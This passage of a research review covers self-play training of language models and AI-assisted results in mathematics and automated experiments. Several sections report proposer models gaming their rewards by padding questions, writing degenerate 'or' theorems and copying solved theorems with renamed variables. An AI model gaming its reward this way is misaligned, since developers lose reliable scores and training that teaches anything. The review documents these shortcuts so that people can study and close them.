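Most of these experiments used models with 3 to 32 billion parameters, and the evidence on how size affects the result is inconsistent. The cross-domain study found that a 7-billion-parameter base model overtook its RL version on the AIME, while at 32 billion parameters the RL version stayed ahead throughout. Yue and colleagues tested a different RL version of a 32-billion-parameter model on the same exam, and the base model overtook it. The training method or the settings for generating answers may matter more than size, and pass@k is sensitive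 to those settings, according to the cross-domain study. In contrast to that study's results on size, *LUMOS* (2026) found that RL's advantage over supervised fine-tuning shrank at 32 billion parameters, and interprets this as a shift from building reasoning ability to sampling more efficiently.

Large training runs differ from small ones in more than the number of parameters. R1-Zero made about 5.3 million attempts at roughly 200,000 questions, while the 450-step run that lost coverage made about 460,000 attempts at 2,000. A larger model can probably also solve a wider range of problems at least occasionally before this training, so fewer groups of attempts provide no training signal. In most of these experiments the model wrote one answer and received one score, whereas an agent can run a program, read the error message and try again. Yue and colleagues themselves suggest that such interaction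 might produce experience beyond what pretraining provides.

None of these studies compared R1-Zero with DeepSeek-V3-Base at large k. DeepSeek has released both models, so an outside team with enough computing power could make this comparison. Only the developers of the leading closed models have the base versions needed to do the same for those models.

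## Whether models can set their own practice problems

In reinforcement learning, a model generates its own attempts at problems, but so far people have written most of the problems. A fixed set also becomes less useful during training, as the model comes to solve some problems every time and still fails the rest. If a model could keep writing problems that it can solve only sometimes, and something could check the answers, training might continue long after the human-written problems had stopped being useful.

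### Rewarding the right difficulty

The usual design is a form of self-play in which a proposer writes problems and a solver attempts them. The two can be one model with two sets of instructions, or two separately trained copies. Developers reward the solver for right answers, but deciding what to reward the proposer for is harder.

If the proposer earns a reward whenever the solver fails, its easiest strategy is to write impossible problems, such as a request for the factors of a 2,000-digit number or a question that leaves out a necessary fact. If it earns a reward whenever the solver succeeds, it can ask for 2 + 2 every time. In both cases, all the solver's attempts get the same score, so the solver learns nothing.

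Researchers therefore reward problems that the solver solves some of the time. If s is the share of attempts that succeed, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, used a reward of 1 − s, with zero for problems that the solver always or never solves. Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *R-Zero*, used 1 − 2|s − ½|, which is highest when half the attempts succeed. Liu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *SPICE*, also put the peak at one half, with a bell-shaped curve:

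$$\exp\left(-\frac{(s(1-s)-0.25)^2}{0.02}\right)$$

For eight attempts, the three rewards are:

| Successful attempts | Absolute Zero | R-Zero | SPICE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 8 | 0 | 0 | 0.04 |
| 1 of 8 | 0.88 | 0.25 | 0.37 |
| 2 of 8 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.82 |
| 4 of 8 | 0.50 | 1 | 1 |
| 6 of 8 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.82 |
| 8 of 8 | 0 | 0 | 0.04 |

The choice of reward affected test scores when Liu, Jin and colleagues trained the same 4-billion-parameter model with each reward in their own system. The model averaged 40.7 percent with Absolute Zero's reward, 43.6 percent with R-Zero's and 44.9 percent with their own.

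### Absolute Zero: problems that a computer can check

In Absolute Zero, one model writes short Python programs and then solves puzzles about them. For example, a program might sort a list and return the second item, so the list 5, 2, 9 gives 5. The solver may have to predict that output, find a list that produces a given output, or write the program from examples of what it does. In the last case, the program also has to work on examples the solver hasn't seen.

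The proposer doesn't need to supply the answer to its problem, because the computer runs the program and records the result. The system rejects programs that crash, use certain risky packages or give different outputs when run twice. Zhao and colleagues started the process with a single example, a program that returns its input unchanged.

A 7-billion-parameter coding model's average score on programming and mathematics tests rose from 40.2 to 50.4 percent. The best comparison model of that size, trained on 57,000 curated problems, scored 48.6. Most of the improvement was in mathematics, where the score rose from 23.9 to 39.1 percent, even though every practice problem was about code.

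Much of that ability probably came from pretraining. The practice problems didn't teach mathematics directly, and the size of the gain depended heavily on the starting model. Coding models with 3 billion and 14 billion parameters gained 5.7 and 13.2 points, while a Llama model with 8 billion gained only 3.2. "Zero data" means nobody supplied problems or answers for this stage of training. The model had already learned from an enormous amount of human code and text and could write sensible programs before self-play began.

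Training the proposer also added surprisingly little. In a test on a general 7-billion-parameter model, the full method raised the average score from 39.8 to 46.8 percent. When Zhao and colleagues trained only the solver, and didn't reward the model for proposing good problems, the average still reached 45.4 percent, so four-fifths of the gain came from a steady supply of checkable problems.

### R-Zero: answers by majority vote

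R-Zero has no outside check on its answers. Huang and colleagues made two copies of a base model, the Challenger and the Solver, and trained them in turn. In each iteration, the Challenger writes 8,000 mathematics questions, and the Solver answers each one ten times. The most common answer becomes the answer key, and a question enters the training set only if three to seven of the ten answers match it. The Challenger loses reward for writing questions that resemble one another.

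After three iterations, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model's average score across seven mathematics tests had risen from 42.6 to 49.1 percent. When an untrained Challenger wrote the questions, the average reached 45.0 percent. Training the question-writer therefore made a larger difference here than in Absolute Zero, though the two experiments used different models and tests.

The s in R-Zero's reward is the share of answers that agree with the most common one, which may be wrong. A badly worded question can split the vote as evenly as a hard one. The majority vote is also least reliable on questions of the most useful difficulty, because those are the ones on which the Solver's answers disagree. In Absolute Zero, by contrast, the answer to a hard problem is as reliable as the answer to an easy one.

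### Why the runs level off

Huang and colleagues found that every model they tested eventually got worse. A model with 0.6 billion parameters peaked after one iteration, while the 4-billion-parameter model improved for three and then declined sharply. In *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity*, Yu, Mou and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern when they tested a related form of self-training on two mathematics models. The models gained 3.2 and 5.3 points by the third iteration, but further training helped little or made them worse.

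Wrong answer keys are one likely cause. According to Liu, Jin and colleagues, the accuracy of R-Zero's keys falls from 79 to 63 percent during training, and the Solver earns a reward for matching a key even when it is wrong.

Another cause is that a proposer can earn its reward without writing better problems. Wei, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Learning What to Practice*, observed that questions in unguided self-play grew longer through story text that added no constraints. A solver may fail such a question more often because there is more to misread, so the question counts as harder. *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (2025), which describes a relative of R-Zero called R-Few, reports that the solver's accuracy dropped sharply each time a new batch of questions arrived. This shows that proposers do succeed at raising difficulty, but a question can be hard for the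 solver without teaching it anything it needs.

The solver can also cause the trouble, because training makes its answers less varied. It then tends to solve a given problem either every time or never, and the proposer gets no reward for any problem it writes.

### A third role to judge the problems

Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, tried to keep a model improving through self-play for much longer. They worked in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a mathematical proof, so wrong answer keys were not a concern. Their goal was for a 7-billion-parameter model, DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, to prove as many as possible of 3,323 theorems, most of them school, competition and undergraduate problems that software had translated into Lean.

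Their method, Self-Guided Self-Play, uses three copies of that model. In each round, the Solver tries every theorem eight times. For each theorem it has never proved, the Conjecturer writes a related theorem that should be easier, and the Solver tries that eight times too. For example, for a problem about the sides of a triangle, the Conjecturer wrote a version that assumed an order for the side lengths, one of the cases a full proof has to cover. The third copy, the Guide, rates each new theorem for clarity and for relevance to the unsolved one.

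The Conjecturer's reward is a product:

$$R=(1-s)\times g$$

Here s is the share of the Solver's attempts that succeed, and g is the Guide's rating on a scale from 0 to 1. If the Solver proves a new theorem in 2 of 8 attempts and the Guide rates it 0.9, the reward is 0.75 × 0.9, or 0.675. The reward is zero if the Solver never succeeds, or if the theorem is among the easiest 30 percent of its batch. Because the two parts multiply, the reward is high only for theorems that are both hard and relevant.

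Without the Guide's rating, more than 80 percent of the Conjecturer's theorems ended up as chains of alternatives joined by "or", compared with fewer than 10 percent of the original theorems, and their conclusions grew to nearly ten times the normal length. The Solver could prove many of these theorems, so it had more problems to train on than with the Guide, but training on them helped it less with the original theorems. With the Guide, new theorems stayed about as short and simple as the originals.

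To compare methods over long runs, Bailey and colleagues fitted a curve to the share of theorems proved at least once:

$$R_C=R_0+\frac{A-R_0}{1+(C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}$$

C is the number of attempts so far, and R₀ is the share of theorems proved at the start. A is the ceiling the curve approaches, C_mid is the number of attempts at which the curve is halfway there, and B sets how steeply it rises. The ceiling for Self-Guided Self-Play was 7 percent higher than the ceiling for the best plain RL method on the same theorems. The self-play run passed plain RL's projected ceiling in fewer than 80 rounds.

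After 200 rounds, the 7-billion-parameter model had found Lean-verified proofs for more of the theorems than a 671-billion-parameter version of the same prover could in four attempts at each. The comparison favours the small model, which had made about 1,600 attempts at every theorem and trained on its successes, but the result is still striking for a model about a hundredth of the size.

Self-play also proved nearly 10 percent of the 1,346 theorems that plain RL had missed. That figure slightly overstates the difference, because the self-play run made twice as many attempts and a second RL run would probably have proved some of those theorems too.

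### What made the difference

Bailey and colleagues removed parts of the method one at a time, and the results suggest that most of its success came from parts other than the Guide. The projected ceiling was 67.1 percent with the Guide and 65.5 percent without it. When they refitted the curve to random halves of the data, the ceiling typically moved by about 1.1 percent, so the gap is not much larger than the uncertainty. However, the run with the Guide was ahead throughout. Without the Guide, the Conjecturer was already writing degenerate theorems, so that run might have fallen further behind if it had been longer.

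Showing the Conjecturer the unsolved theorems mattered more. Without them or a Guide, it wrote many hard theorems, but self-play did no better than plain RL. When Bailey and colleagues showed it the unsolved theorems but kept its parameters fixed, self-play beat plain RL until the Solver had mastered the kinds of theorems that this Conjecturer could write. The Conjecturer therefore needed both the unsolved theorems and continued training.

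The Solver's training method was just as important. One popular RL method quickly made the Solver's proofs so uniform that it proved nearly every new theorem in either all of its attempts or none. This left the Conjecturer with almost no reward to learn from, and the whole system did no better than the RL method would have done alone. Bailey and colleagues avoided this by training the Solver only on correct proofs of theorems that it proved in at most half of its attempts.

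People still contributed a good deal. They had supplied the target theorems in their original form and built the proof checker. The researchers also tuned the Guide's rubric by hand during a long trial run, reading the Conjecturer's theorems for flaws and instructing the Guide to mark them down. The final rubric gives an automatic zero to a conclusion with several unrelated alternatives, which is the shortcut the Conjecturer takes without the Guide. One OpenAI model also removed theorems that seemed impossible to prove, and another wrote 2,048 sample ratings to teach the Guide the right format.

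In their survey, Yang and colleagues distinguish the human effort needed during training from the human knowledge that went into its goals, tools and starting data. Self-Guided Self-Play needs hardly any human effort once training has started, but it needs a great deal of human knowledge. Bailey and colleagues expect that harder problems will require a Guide that learns during training, because what counts as a helpful stepping stone will change.

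### Rewarding problems for what they teach

Two problems that the solver solves a quarter of the time may be very different as training material. *CompassPlay* (2026) describes a reward that tries to measure the difference directly. Training on a problem shifts the model's parameters in a particular direction, called the gradient. CompassPlay compares that direction, g, with the direction that would improve the solver on a set of reference problems, h:

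$$\cos(g,h)=\frac{g\cdot h}{\lVert g\rVert\,\lVert h\rVert}$$

The result is 1 if both point the same way, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if training on the new problem would undo progress on the reference set.

The researchers tested this in Absolute Zero's setting, with a 7-billion-parameter coding model and 32 human-written mathematics problems as the reference set. They averaged three runs with Absolute Zero's reward and three with their own:

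| What the proposer learned from | Programming tests | Mathematics tests |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (one run) | 55.0% | 48.0% |
| Absolute Zero's difficulty reward | 56.9% | 47.7% |
| CompassPlay's reward | 58.4% | 50.4% |

The difficulty reward did not improve mathematics results here, which fits Zhao and colleagues' finding that training the proposer added little. CompassPlay's gain on programming looks reliable. On mathematics, its scores varied by about 2.9 points from run to run, so the 2.7-point gain could be partly due to chance. The gain also depended on a little human data, since the 32 reference problems came with solutions.

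A second experiment used Bailey and colleagues' 3,323 theorems. This time the proposer was given a theorem that the solver had already proved, and its proof served as the reference. The proposer soon learned to copy the theorem, because a copy has a nearly perfect alignment score. By the 75th iteration, 96 percent of the eligible new theorems were near-copies, many with only the names changed. The researchers then multiplied the reward by one minus the share of overlapping text. With this correction, a copy with an alignment of 0.9 and an overlap of 90 percent earns 0.09, while a new theorem with an alignment of 0.4 and an overlap of 30 percent earns 0.28. The corrected CompassPlay proved as many theorems as training with a difficulty reward did in 150 iterations, using 40 percent less processor time, although each result comes from a single run.

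The same thing happened with the chains of "or". A proposer trained for long enough on any scoring formula tends to find problems that score well but teach little. So far, people have had to notice each shortcut and close it.

Wei and colleagues' system, DiagEvo, uses the solver's mistakes instead. A separate model compares a failed attempt with one that reached the majority answer and records the cause of the mistake, such as forgetting to check when two quantities can be equal. The proposer then writes new problems that target the most frequent causes. The system also drops a question if its two most common answers get similar numbers of votes, which removes some of the least reliable answer keys.

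### Whether self-play needs new information

Liu, Jin and colleagues attribute plateaus partly to the proposer and the solver knowing the same things. In their system, SPICE, the proposer reads a passage from one of 20,000 web documents and writes a question whose answer is in the passage. The solver has to answer without seeing the passage.

Early in training, the proposer turned a passage about the solar system into a question about the Moon's diameter, which the passage states. Later, from the same passage, it described an alien planet whose moon exactly covers its sun during an eclipse, and asked how far away that sun must be. The solver had to work this out from the other sizes and distances, but the correct answer was still a figure in the passage, so it didn't depend on the model's own arithmetic.

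SPICE raised the average score of a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model across 11 tests from 35.8 to 44.9 percent. In the same comparison, R-Zero reached 39.5 percent and Absolute Zero 40.7. A fifth of SPICE's total gain came from one test of school mathematics, on which the model scored 72.6 percent before SPICE training. Huang and colleagues measured 87.8 percent for the same starting model on that test, so some of the improvement may come from learning to answer in the expected format. The other self-play methods had the same advantage, so the comparison between methods is more reliable than the total gain.

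In a separate test, SPICE reached 43.9 percent with documents and 40.7 percent without them. The documents provide answer keys and variety, which is hard for models to produce alone. When Yu and colleagues had several models write 1,000 requests each without examples, the most varied set contained the equivalent of 12 distinct kinds of request. Basing the requests on a human-written collection raised this number to 29.

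In *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain*, Liu, Qi and colleagues (2026) extend to self-play the objection that a model's own output contains nothing new, though they accept that computation can make more of that output learnable. For instance, writing and running a program is easy, but working backwards from the output to the program is hard, so the solver can learn from the exercise even though the same model wrote it. They argue that such exercises run out unless the model gets new material.

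They try to measure how much a model can learn from a dataset. Random digits contain a lot of information but no pattern, and one sentence repeated a million times has a pattern but hardly any information, so a model learns very little from either. Their measure is the difference between how badly the model predicts each token when it first meets it and how badly it predicts the same token after training:

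$$\sum_i\left(\log_2\frac{1}{P_i(z_i)}-\log_2\frac{1}{P_M(z_i)}\right)$$

P_i is the model's probability for token z_i just before training on it, and P_M is its probability after training. If the loss averages 1.2 bits per token under P_i and 1.0 under P_M, a million tokens contain 200,000 bits that this model could learn.

When Liu, Qi and colleagues applied this to problems from self-play like Absolute Zero's, the amount rose and fell sharply between iterations instead of growing steadily. They propose three remedies: improving the proposer and checker along with the solver, giving the model more capacity or thinking time as it improves, and having it look for outside information that addresses its current weaknesses.

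Their experiments were small, and they acknowledge that the measure is new and that not everything a model can learn is useful. The evidence that outside material is necessary is also mixed. Wei and colleagues compared several systems on nine tests, taking the scores for Absolute Zero, SPICE and R-Few from another paper:

| System | Main outside input during self-play | Qwen3, 4 billion | Qwen3, 8 billion |
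|---|---|---|---|
| No self-play | none | 41.8% | 50.0% |
| Absolute Zero | a program that runs code | 46.9% | 52.8% |
| R-Zero | none | 47.9% | 53.8% |
| R-Few | some human-written examples | 49.9% | 55.1% |
| SPICE | web documents | 50.2% | 53.9% |
| DiagEvo | a separate model that diagnoses mistakes | 53.5% | 57.4% |

SPICE, which uses documents, scored 2.3 points higher than R-Zero with the smaller model but only 0.1 higher with the larger one. DiagEvo did better than SPICE with both models, without documents or human examples. Its diagnosing model had 4 billion parameters, and replacing it with a 235-billion-parameter model added less than a point, so the gain probably doesn't come mainly from a stronger teacher. But the diagnosing model, unlike the models it helped, had been through post-training and may have passed some of the benefit on to them.

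Self-Guided Self-Play also kept improving for 200 rounds without any new documents, although its proof checker provided outside information. One plausible explanation is that self-play needs either a reliable check or new material, and that R-Zero stalls early because it has neither.

### What board games had

Like Go, mathematics in Lean has exact rules, practice that is easy to generate, and clear results. Programming puzzles come close. But AlphaZero did not need a Guide, target problems, or anyone to check its games for signs of cheating.

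Self-play works in Go partly because two equal players each win about half their games, so a program that plays against itself always practices at its own level. A more important reason is that beating the opponent is the skill the developers want. If one side finds a trick that wins, either it is a good move or the other side learns to answer it. A model that proposes problems has a different goal from the model that solves them, and no opponent penalizes it for writing useless ones, so it can earn full reward indefinitely with theorems that nobody needs.

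Mathematics also lacks Go's fixed starting position and single aim. There are endless true statements, and no final score to show which are worth proving. Bailey and colleagues used 3,323 human-written problems as targets. A system that had run out of such problems would also have to choose its own targets.

Most other tasks also lack an automatic way to check answers, and Yu and colleagues found that studies of self-play are concentrated in fields that have one. Essays, business plans and research proposals need a judge, and model judges are easy to mislead. On 150 comparisons in which length, formatting or a confident tone could distract from quality, DeepSeek-V3.2 chose the better answer only 36 percent of the time, which is worse than chance. With an explicit rubric, it chose correctly 75 percent of the time. *J-Zero* (2026) extends self-play to such tasks by adding a judge to the proposer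 and solver. But a judge built from the same model is likely to make the same mistakes as the solver, so J-Zero may have the same problem as R-Zero's majority votes.

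## What automated experiments and proof checking have produced beyond human writing

In mathematics and computer science, where a program can confirm a new answer, language models now commonly produce correct results that nobody knew before. Human writing is therefore not a firm limit on what they can produce. How much we can infer from these results about the need for human data depends on what people contributed and on whether any model learned from the results afterwards.

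### AlphaProof

AlphaProof, the DeepMind program that Silver and Sutton cite, writes its proofs in Lean. Few problems exist in Lean, so DeepMind used a model to translate ordinary mathematics problems into it. According to a press summary by Nature Asia (2025), this produced 80 million formal statements, which AlphaProof then learned to prove through RL. Some translations were bound to be wrong, but this did little harm because a mistranslated problem is still a precise statement that the program can try to prove or disprove, and Lean can reliably check the attempt.

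For the hardest problems, AlphaProof kept training after receiving the question. It generated many variants of the problem, such as special cases and generalisations, trained on them, and returned to the original once it had improved. The Conjecturer in Self-Guided Self-Play serves a similar purpose.

Google DeepMind (2024) reported that AlphaProof and a geometry program, AlphaGeometry 2, together solved four of the six problems at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, a silver-medal score. People had translated the problems into Lean by hand, and some solutions took days, while contestants get nine hours. AlphaProof's training set is better evidence of going beyond human writing than the medal is, because the organisers already had solutions to all six problems. Nobody had written most of the proofs in the training set before, and AlphaProof improved by learning from them. In the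 later cases below, a model found something new while it was running, but there is no report that the discovery then became training data.

### AlphaEvolve

AlphaEvolve, which DeepMind introduced in May 2025, searches for better programs. A person supplies a starting program and a scoring function. Language models receive some of the earlier programs with their scores and propose changes, and a computer runs and scores each new version. The best versions go into a database that is used to build the next round of prompts. The models' parameters don't change, so all the improvements are stored in the database.

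DeepMind reported that AlphaEvolve had found a way to multiply two 4-by-4 grids of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than Volker Strassen's 1969 method needs. The schoolbook method takes 64. Strassen showed how to multiply 2-by-2 grids with seven multiplications instead of eight, and applying his method twice brings the 4-by-4 case down to 49.

Javier Gómez-Serrano and colleagues later tried the system on 67 problems from several areas of mathematics. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) reports that it slightly improved on the best known solution to 23, matched it on 36 and fell short on the other eight. Gómez-Serrano thought that an expert in the right area could have found any one of these improvements with a few months' work. The achievement was to cover so many areas at once. The method works only on problems whose solutions can be given a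 numerical score, and a high score proves only that a solution is better than earlier ones, not that it is the best possible.

Chen and colleagues list AlphaEvolve among the systems whose discoveries are used to improve the infrastructure of AI development. DeepMind has said, for example, that faster code from AlphaEvolve cut the training time of its Gemini models by about 1 percent. This speedup doesn't give the models anything new to learn from.

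### Navier–Stokes

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. For about 90 years, mathematicians did not know whether a smooth flow in three dimensions always stays smooth or can reach infinite speed in a finite time. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced a proof that it can. In the proof, a smooth outside force acts on a fluid that starts at rest, and a vortex spirals inwards and stretches until its speed grows without bound, while its energy stays finite.

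About 10,000 agents running on an unreleased model found the proof 88 hours after the first agent started. If all of them had run the whole time, they would have done a century of one agent's continuous work. They wrote roughly 130 billion tokens, nearly three times as many as Olmo 3's entire post-training used. GPT-6 Astra then took 17 hours to translate the proof into Lean and check it.

OpenAI's staff gave different groups of agents different versions of the question, some asking for a proof that flows stay smooth and others for a counterexample. Meanwhile, about 100 agents had solved a similar problem for the Euler equations, which describe fluids without friction. The staff saw this as promising, so they moved agents from other problems and put the Euler solution into their prompts. They also had a coding tool collect the most useful ideas from each group and pass them to the others.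 By this account, people managed the search but contributed no mathematical ideas of their own. Partway through, the staff switched the agents to a version of the model with more training, but OpenAI describes reusing results only through prompts.

The main idea came from the mathematicians Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*. They build a flow from infinitely many layers, each well behaved, whose sum blows up. By 2023 they had used this method to prove blowup for a version of the Euler equations. Each layer needed only a smooth force, but the total force was too irregular for the prize problem. The agents completed the remaining step by finding a way to keep the total force smooth. Charles Fefferman, who wrote the official description of the problem, called Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa the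 heroes of the story.

OpenAI may also have benefited from the work of Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, who had been working on closely related problems, partly with OpenAI's models. Buckmaster appeared to raise this possibility, but OpenAI denies that its researchers or agents saw the work. In its announcement, OpenAI said that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products was unlikely to have helped improve its models, but did not rule it out. The company has also said that Buckmaster's prompts from the preceding two months could not have influenced the model. Whatever happened in this case, experts who use a model for research can leave a record of the kind of reasoning that developers otherwise have to buy.

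### Two assumptions about hard problems

3SUM is the problem of deciding whether any three numbers in a list of n add up to zero. The textbook method takes about n² steps. Finding the shortest route between every pair of n places takes about n³. For decades nobody could lower either exponent, and computer scientists came to assume that nobody ever would. They used these assumptions to argue that many other problems must be hard too.

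Alman and Vassilevska Williams (2026), in *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP*, refuted both. The exponents fall to 1.9992 and 2.9995. For a billion numbers, the first of these reduces the step count by a factor of

$$\left(10^{9}\right)^{0.0008}\approx 1.017$$

or less than 2 percent, and that ignores a fixed overhead that the paper describes as enormous. The result is important because it breaks the assumptions, and because known links between problems turn it into faster methods for dozens of others.

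An unreleased Anthropic model found the algorithm when an employee asked it to verify and improve some cryptographic schemes whose security depended on a related problem being hard. The model instead found a faster way to solve that problem, first for typical cases and then for all cases. The session took 16 million tokens, about one eight-thousandth of what the Navier–Stokes agents wrote, with no human input after the initial request.

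The algorithm has to compute scattered entries of a very large matrix product. It adapts a method that Don Coppersmith published in 1982, based on a 1981 identity by Arnold Schönhage. Coppersmith's method computes the whole product by repeatedly splitting it into smaller ones, while the new algorithm follows only the branches that contribute to a wanted entry. This saves much work only because many entries share branches in Schönhage's identity. Alman and Vassilevska Williams had tried the same kind of shortcut with a later, better-known set of identities and failed.

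They then spent time understanding, simplifying and extending what the model had produced, and replaced one of its steps with published results. After they finished the paper, another run of an Anthropic model checked the main theorems in Lean. This is strong evidence that models are not limited to imitating what humans have written, because two leading specialists had been looking in nearly the right place and the model found what they had missed. Human text was still valuable, since without Coppersmith's and Schönhage's papers the model would have had to invent a good deal more.

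### A proof that nobody has read

The Riemann hypothesis, proposed in 1859, puts a tight bound on how far the number of primes below any point can stray from a standard estimate. It is equivalent to a claim about where a certain function equals zero. In August 2026 Anthropic reported that an unreleased version of Claude had failed to prove the hypothesis but, drawing on decades of earlier research, had raised the share of zeros known to satisfy it from 41.6 to 67.2 percent. On 20 November Alpöge released a full proof, made with Claude.

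The proof of the Riemann Hypothesis consists of 17 million lines of Lean. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it a day later, after four checks. Experts had already confirmed that Mathlib, a shared library of mathematics in Lean, states the hypothesis correctly. Dozens of people compiled the code, two separate tools confirmed that its final theorem is the one in Mathlib, and several independent proof checkers accepted every step. Only the first check depended on human mathematical judgement, and it covered a single statement, so very little expert work allowed the checkers to certify a large amount of new mathematics.

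People contributed far more to the search for the claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis than to the earlier 3SUM session, perhaps because harder problems need more human guidance. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, summarises press accounts of months of repeated work in which Alpöge, a number theorist, guided Claude. In it, another specialist says the argument draws on most of the number theory of the past 50 years. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), Alpöge began the search in a simpler setting and then moved to another where combining two ideas seemed possible. Alpöge also says that Claude came up with a key step near the end of the proof.

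Alpöge said that written versions of the proof ran to more than 250,000 pages. In *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, the mathematician Terence Tao (2026) ranked three AI-assisted results from that day by how well people had digested them, and put this one last. He put first a proof that solutions of the Euler equations can blow up with no outside force, which already had a readable version. The same result for Navier–Stokes came second. Its proof used a strategy that specialists had expected to work, which is to find an approximate solution by computer and then prove that a true one lies close to it.

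### How far the proofs count against a human ceiling

These results refute the strongest form of the claim about imitation, because models trained on human text have produced correct mathematics that their sources did not contain and that experts had failed to find. A model can find a proof that no expert has demonstrated, as long as something can check it.

These results are much weaker evidence that models could have done without human text. All the systems began with a pretrained language model, and the biggest results used specific ideas from the literature. DeepMind tested whether human games were necessary for Go by training a program without them. Nobody has started from the axioms of mathematics, with no human writing, and reached results like these. Mathematicians also chose every question, and they knew from their earlier failures which ones were worth a few million dollars of computation.

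It is also unclear how much such discoveries will help the next models. The Riemann proof has perhaps 200 million tokens, assuming a dozen per line. That is less than 1/200,000 of the largest disclosed pretraining set, too little to relieve a shortage of data. Its value would come from being above the human-quality ceiling, but Davidson's paradigm tax suggests that a model may need many explanations and examples of a new technique before it can use it well. Two people have started writing these for 3SUM, but nobody can do the same for the Riemann proof until someone works out what its techniques are.

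The published evidence of transfer is confined to areas close to mathematics. The 3SUM discovery began as a task in cryptography, a field distinct from mathematics but close to it. AlphaProof did less well outside competition-style mathematics, and its developers named other kinds of difficult problem as a limitation, according to Nature Asia. Better proofs may well make a model better at reasoning in general, but a proof of the Riemann hypothesis would not measure that improvement.

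The proofs also didn't depend on any new facts about the physical world, but finding out whether a catalyst works or a training method scales requires an experiment.

### When the check is an experiment

Machine learning is the easiest experimental field to automate because its experiments run on computers. In March 2026 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy published autoresearch, a small system in which an agent edits the training code of a small language model, trains the model for five minutes and keeps the change if the loss falls. Karpathy reported that about 700 attempts over two days produced about 20 improvements. These also worked on a larger model, and together they cut the training time needed to match GPT-2 by 11 percent, from 2.02 hours to 1.80. People supplied the original code and the measure of success. The agent's parameters didn't change, so here too the model didn't learn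 from what it discovered.

The test on a larger model was important because, if a useless change has a 5 percent chance of looking like an improvement, 700 useless changes will produce about 35 false discoveries. Mathematics doesn't have this problem, because wrong proofs don't pass by chance.

Automated research is less convincing when its output is a paper than when it is a lower loss. Chen and colleagues describe systems that write fluent papers whose claims are hard to audit. They also point out that choosing a research direction is only partly a verification problem. A system that could check any claim perfectly would still have to decide which claims are worth checking.

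Physical laboratories have the same difficulties and are slower. In early 2026, OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks reported that GPT-5 had used an automated laboratory to lower the cost of making a protein in a mixture of cell extracts. GPT-5 proposed recipes, robots mixed and measured them, and the results went into the model's next prompt. After about 36,000 reactions in six rounds, the cost was 40 percent below the previous best. The measurements provided information that was not in any existing text, so this is a small example of filling a gap in coverage without a human demonstration. People still chose the protein, built the laboratory and decided what to measure.

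Automated experiments can also produce wrong results. In 2023 a team in Berkeley reported that its A-Lab, a robotic laboratory guided by AI, had made 41 of 58 target compounds in 17 days of continuous work. Other chemists re-examined the X-ray data and argued that the automatic analysis had misidentified many of the products and that none of the products was a new material. A model trained on the laboratory's original results would have learned those mistakes.

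### Checks per day

The most obvious difference between these kinds of check is speed. A-Lab tried about 350 recipes in its 17 days, or roughly 20 a day. Kourabi and Patel (2026) report in *RL Environments and RL for Science* that developers can run more than 10,000 coding environments at once. If each attempt takes ten minutes, that allows 1.4 million attempts a day.

Noise widens the gap. Suppose that a new recipe is better than the old one by an amount d, and that repeated measurements of the same recipe vary with a standard deviation of σ. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference, with a 5 percent risk of a false alarm, a laboratory has to measure each recipe about

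$$n\approx 16\left(\frac{\sigma}{d}\right)^{2}$$

times. If the noise is as large as the improvement, each recipe needs 16 measurements, or 32 for the pair. If the noise is twice as large, each needs 64. A proof needs to pass only once.

The table uses round numbers for one machine of each kind. It assumes that noise is as large as the improvement in the training runs and twice as large as the improvement in the assay, a laboratory test that here uses all 384 small wells of a standard plate.

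| Check | Time per round | Results per day | Results needed for one answer | Answers per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proof checker on one processor core | 10 seconds | 8,640 | 1 | 8,640 |
| Short training run on one chip | 5 minutes | 288 | 32 | 9 |
| Assay on one plate | 1 day | 384 | 128 | 3 |

The training run in the table is very small. Penedo and colleagues compared web datasets by training models with 1.71 billion parameters, each of which took about 3.6 × 10²¹ operations. A chip that performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second would need 2,500 hours to train one of these models, so a hundred such chips could complete about one run a day. Tests at the scale of a leading model take weeks and can cost many millions of dollars. Researchers therefore rely on small runs and hope the results hold for large ones, but the work on filtering has shown that they sometimes don't.

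Money can buy more plates and chips, but it does less to increase the number of rounds, because an experiment that builds on an earlier result has to wait for that result. GPT-5 could test thousands of mixtures at a time but had only six chances to learn from the results and change its approach. AlphaGo Zero finished about 1.6 million games a day and could adjust its play as the results came in. A laboratory whose assay takes a day gets at most 365 rounds a year, however many robots it owns. For a crop trial or a drug that takes months to work, the number is closer to one or two.

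## How far progress still depends on paid experts

Most professional work, such as writing a merger memo or an advertising plan, can't be checked automatically the way mathematics can. AI companies therefore pay people to write the tasks and the standards for grading them.

Much of the public information about this business comes from companies that sell the data. Barber and Denain gathered answers from 18 people for Epoch AI in early 2026 to get a wider view. Some also worked for sellers, namely start-ups that build RL environments, while others worked at AI developers that buy them.

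### How experts build a task

An RL environment consists of the actions a model can take and the software and files it acts on. For a coding task, this may be little more than a copy of a program with a failing test. For office work, engineers build replicas of websites, spreadsheet programs or financial terminals, and one replica can host hundreds of tasks. Each task has a prompt that sets the goal and a grader that scores the result.

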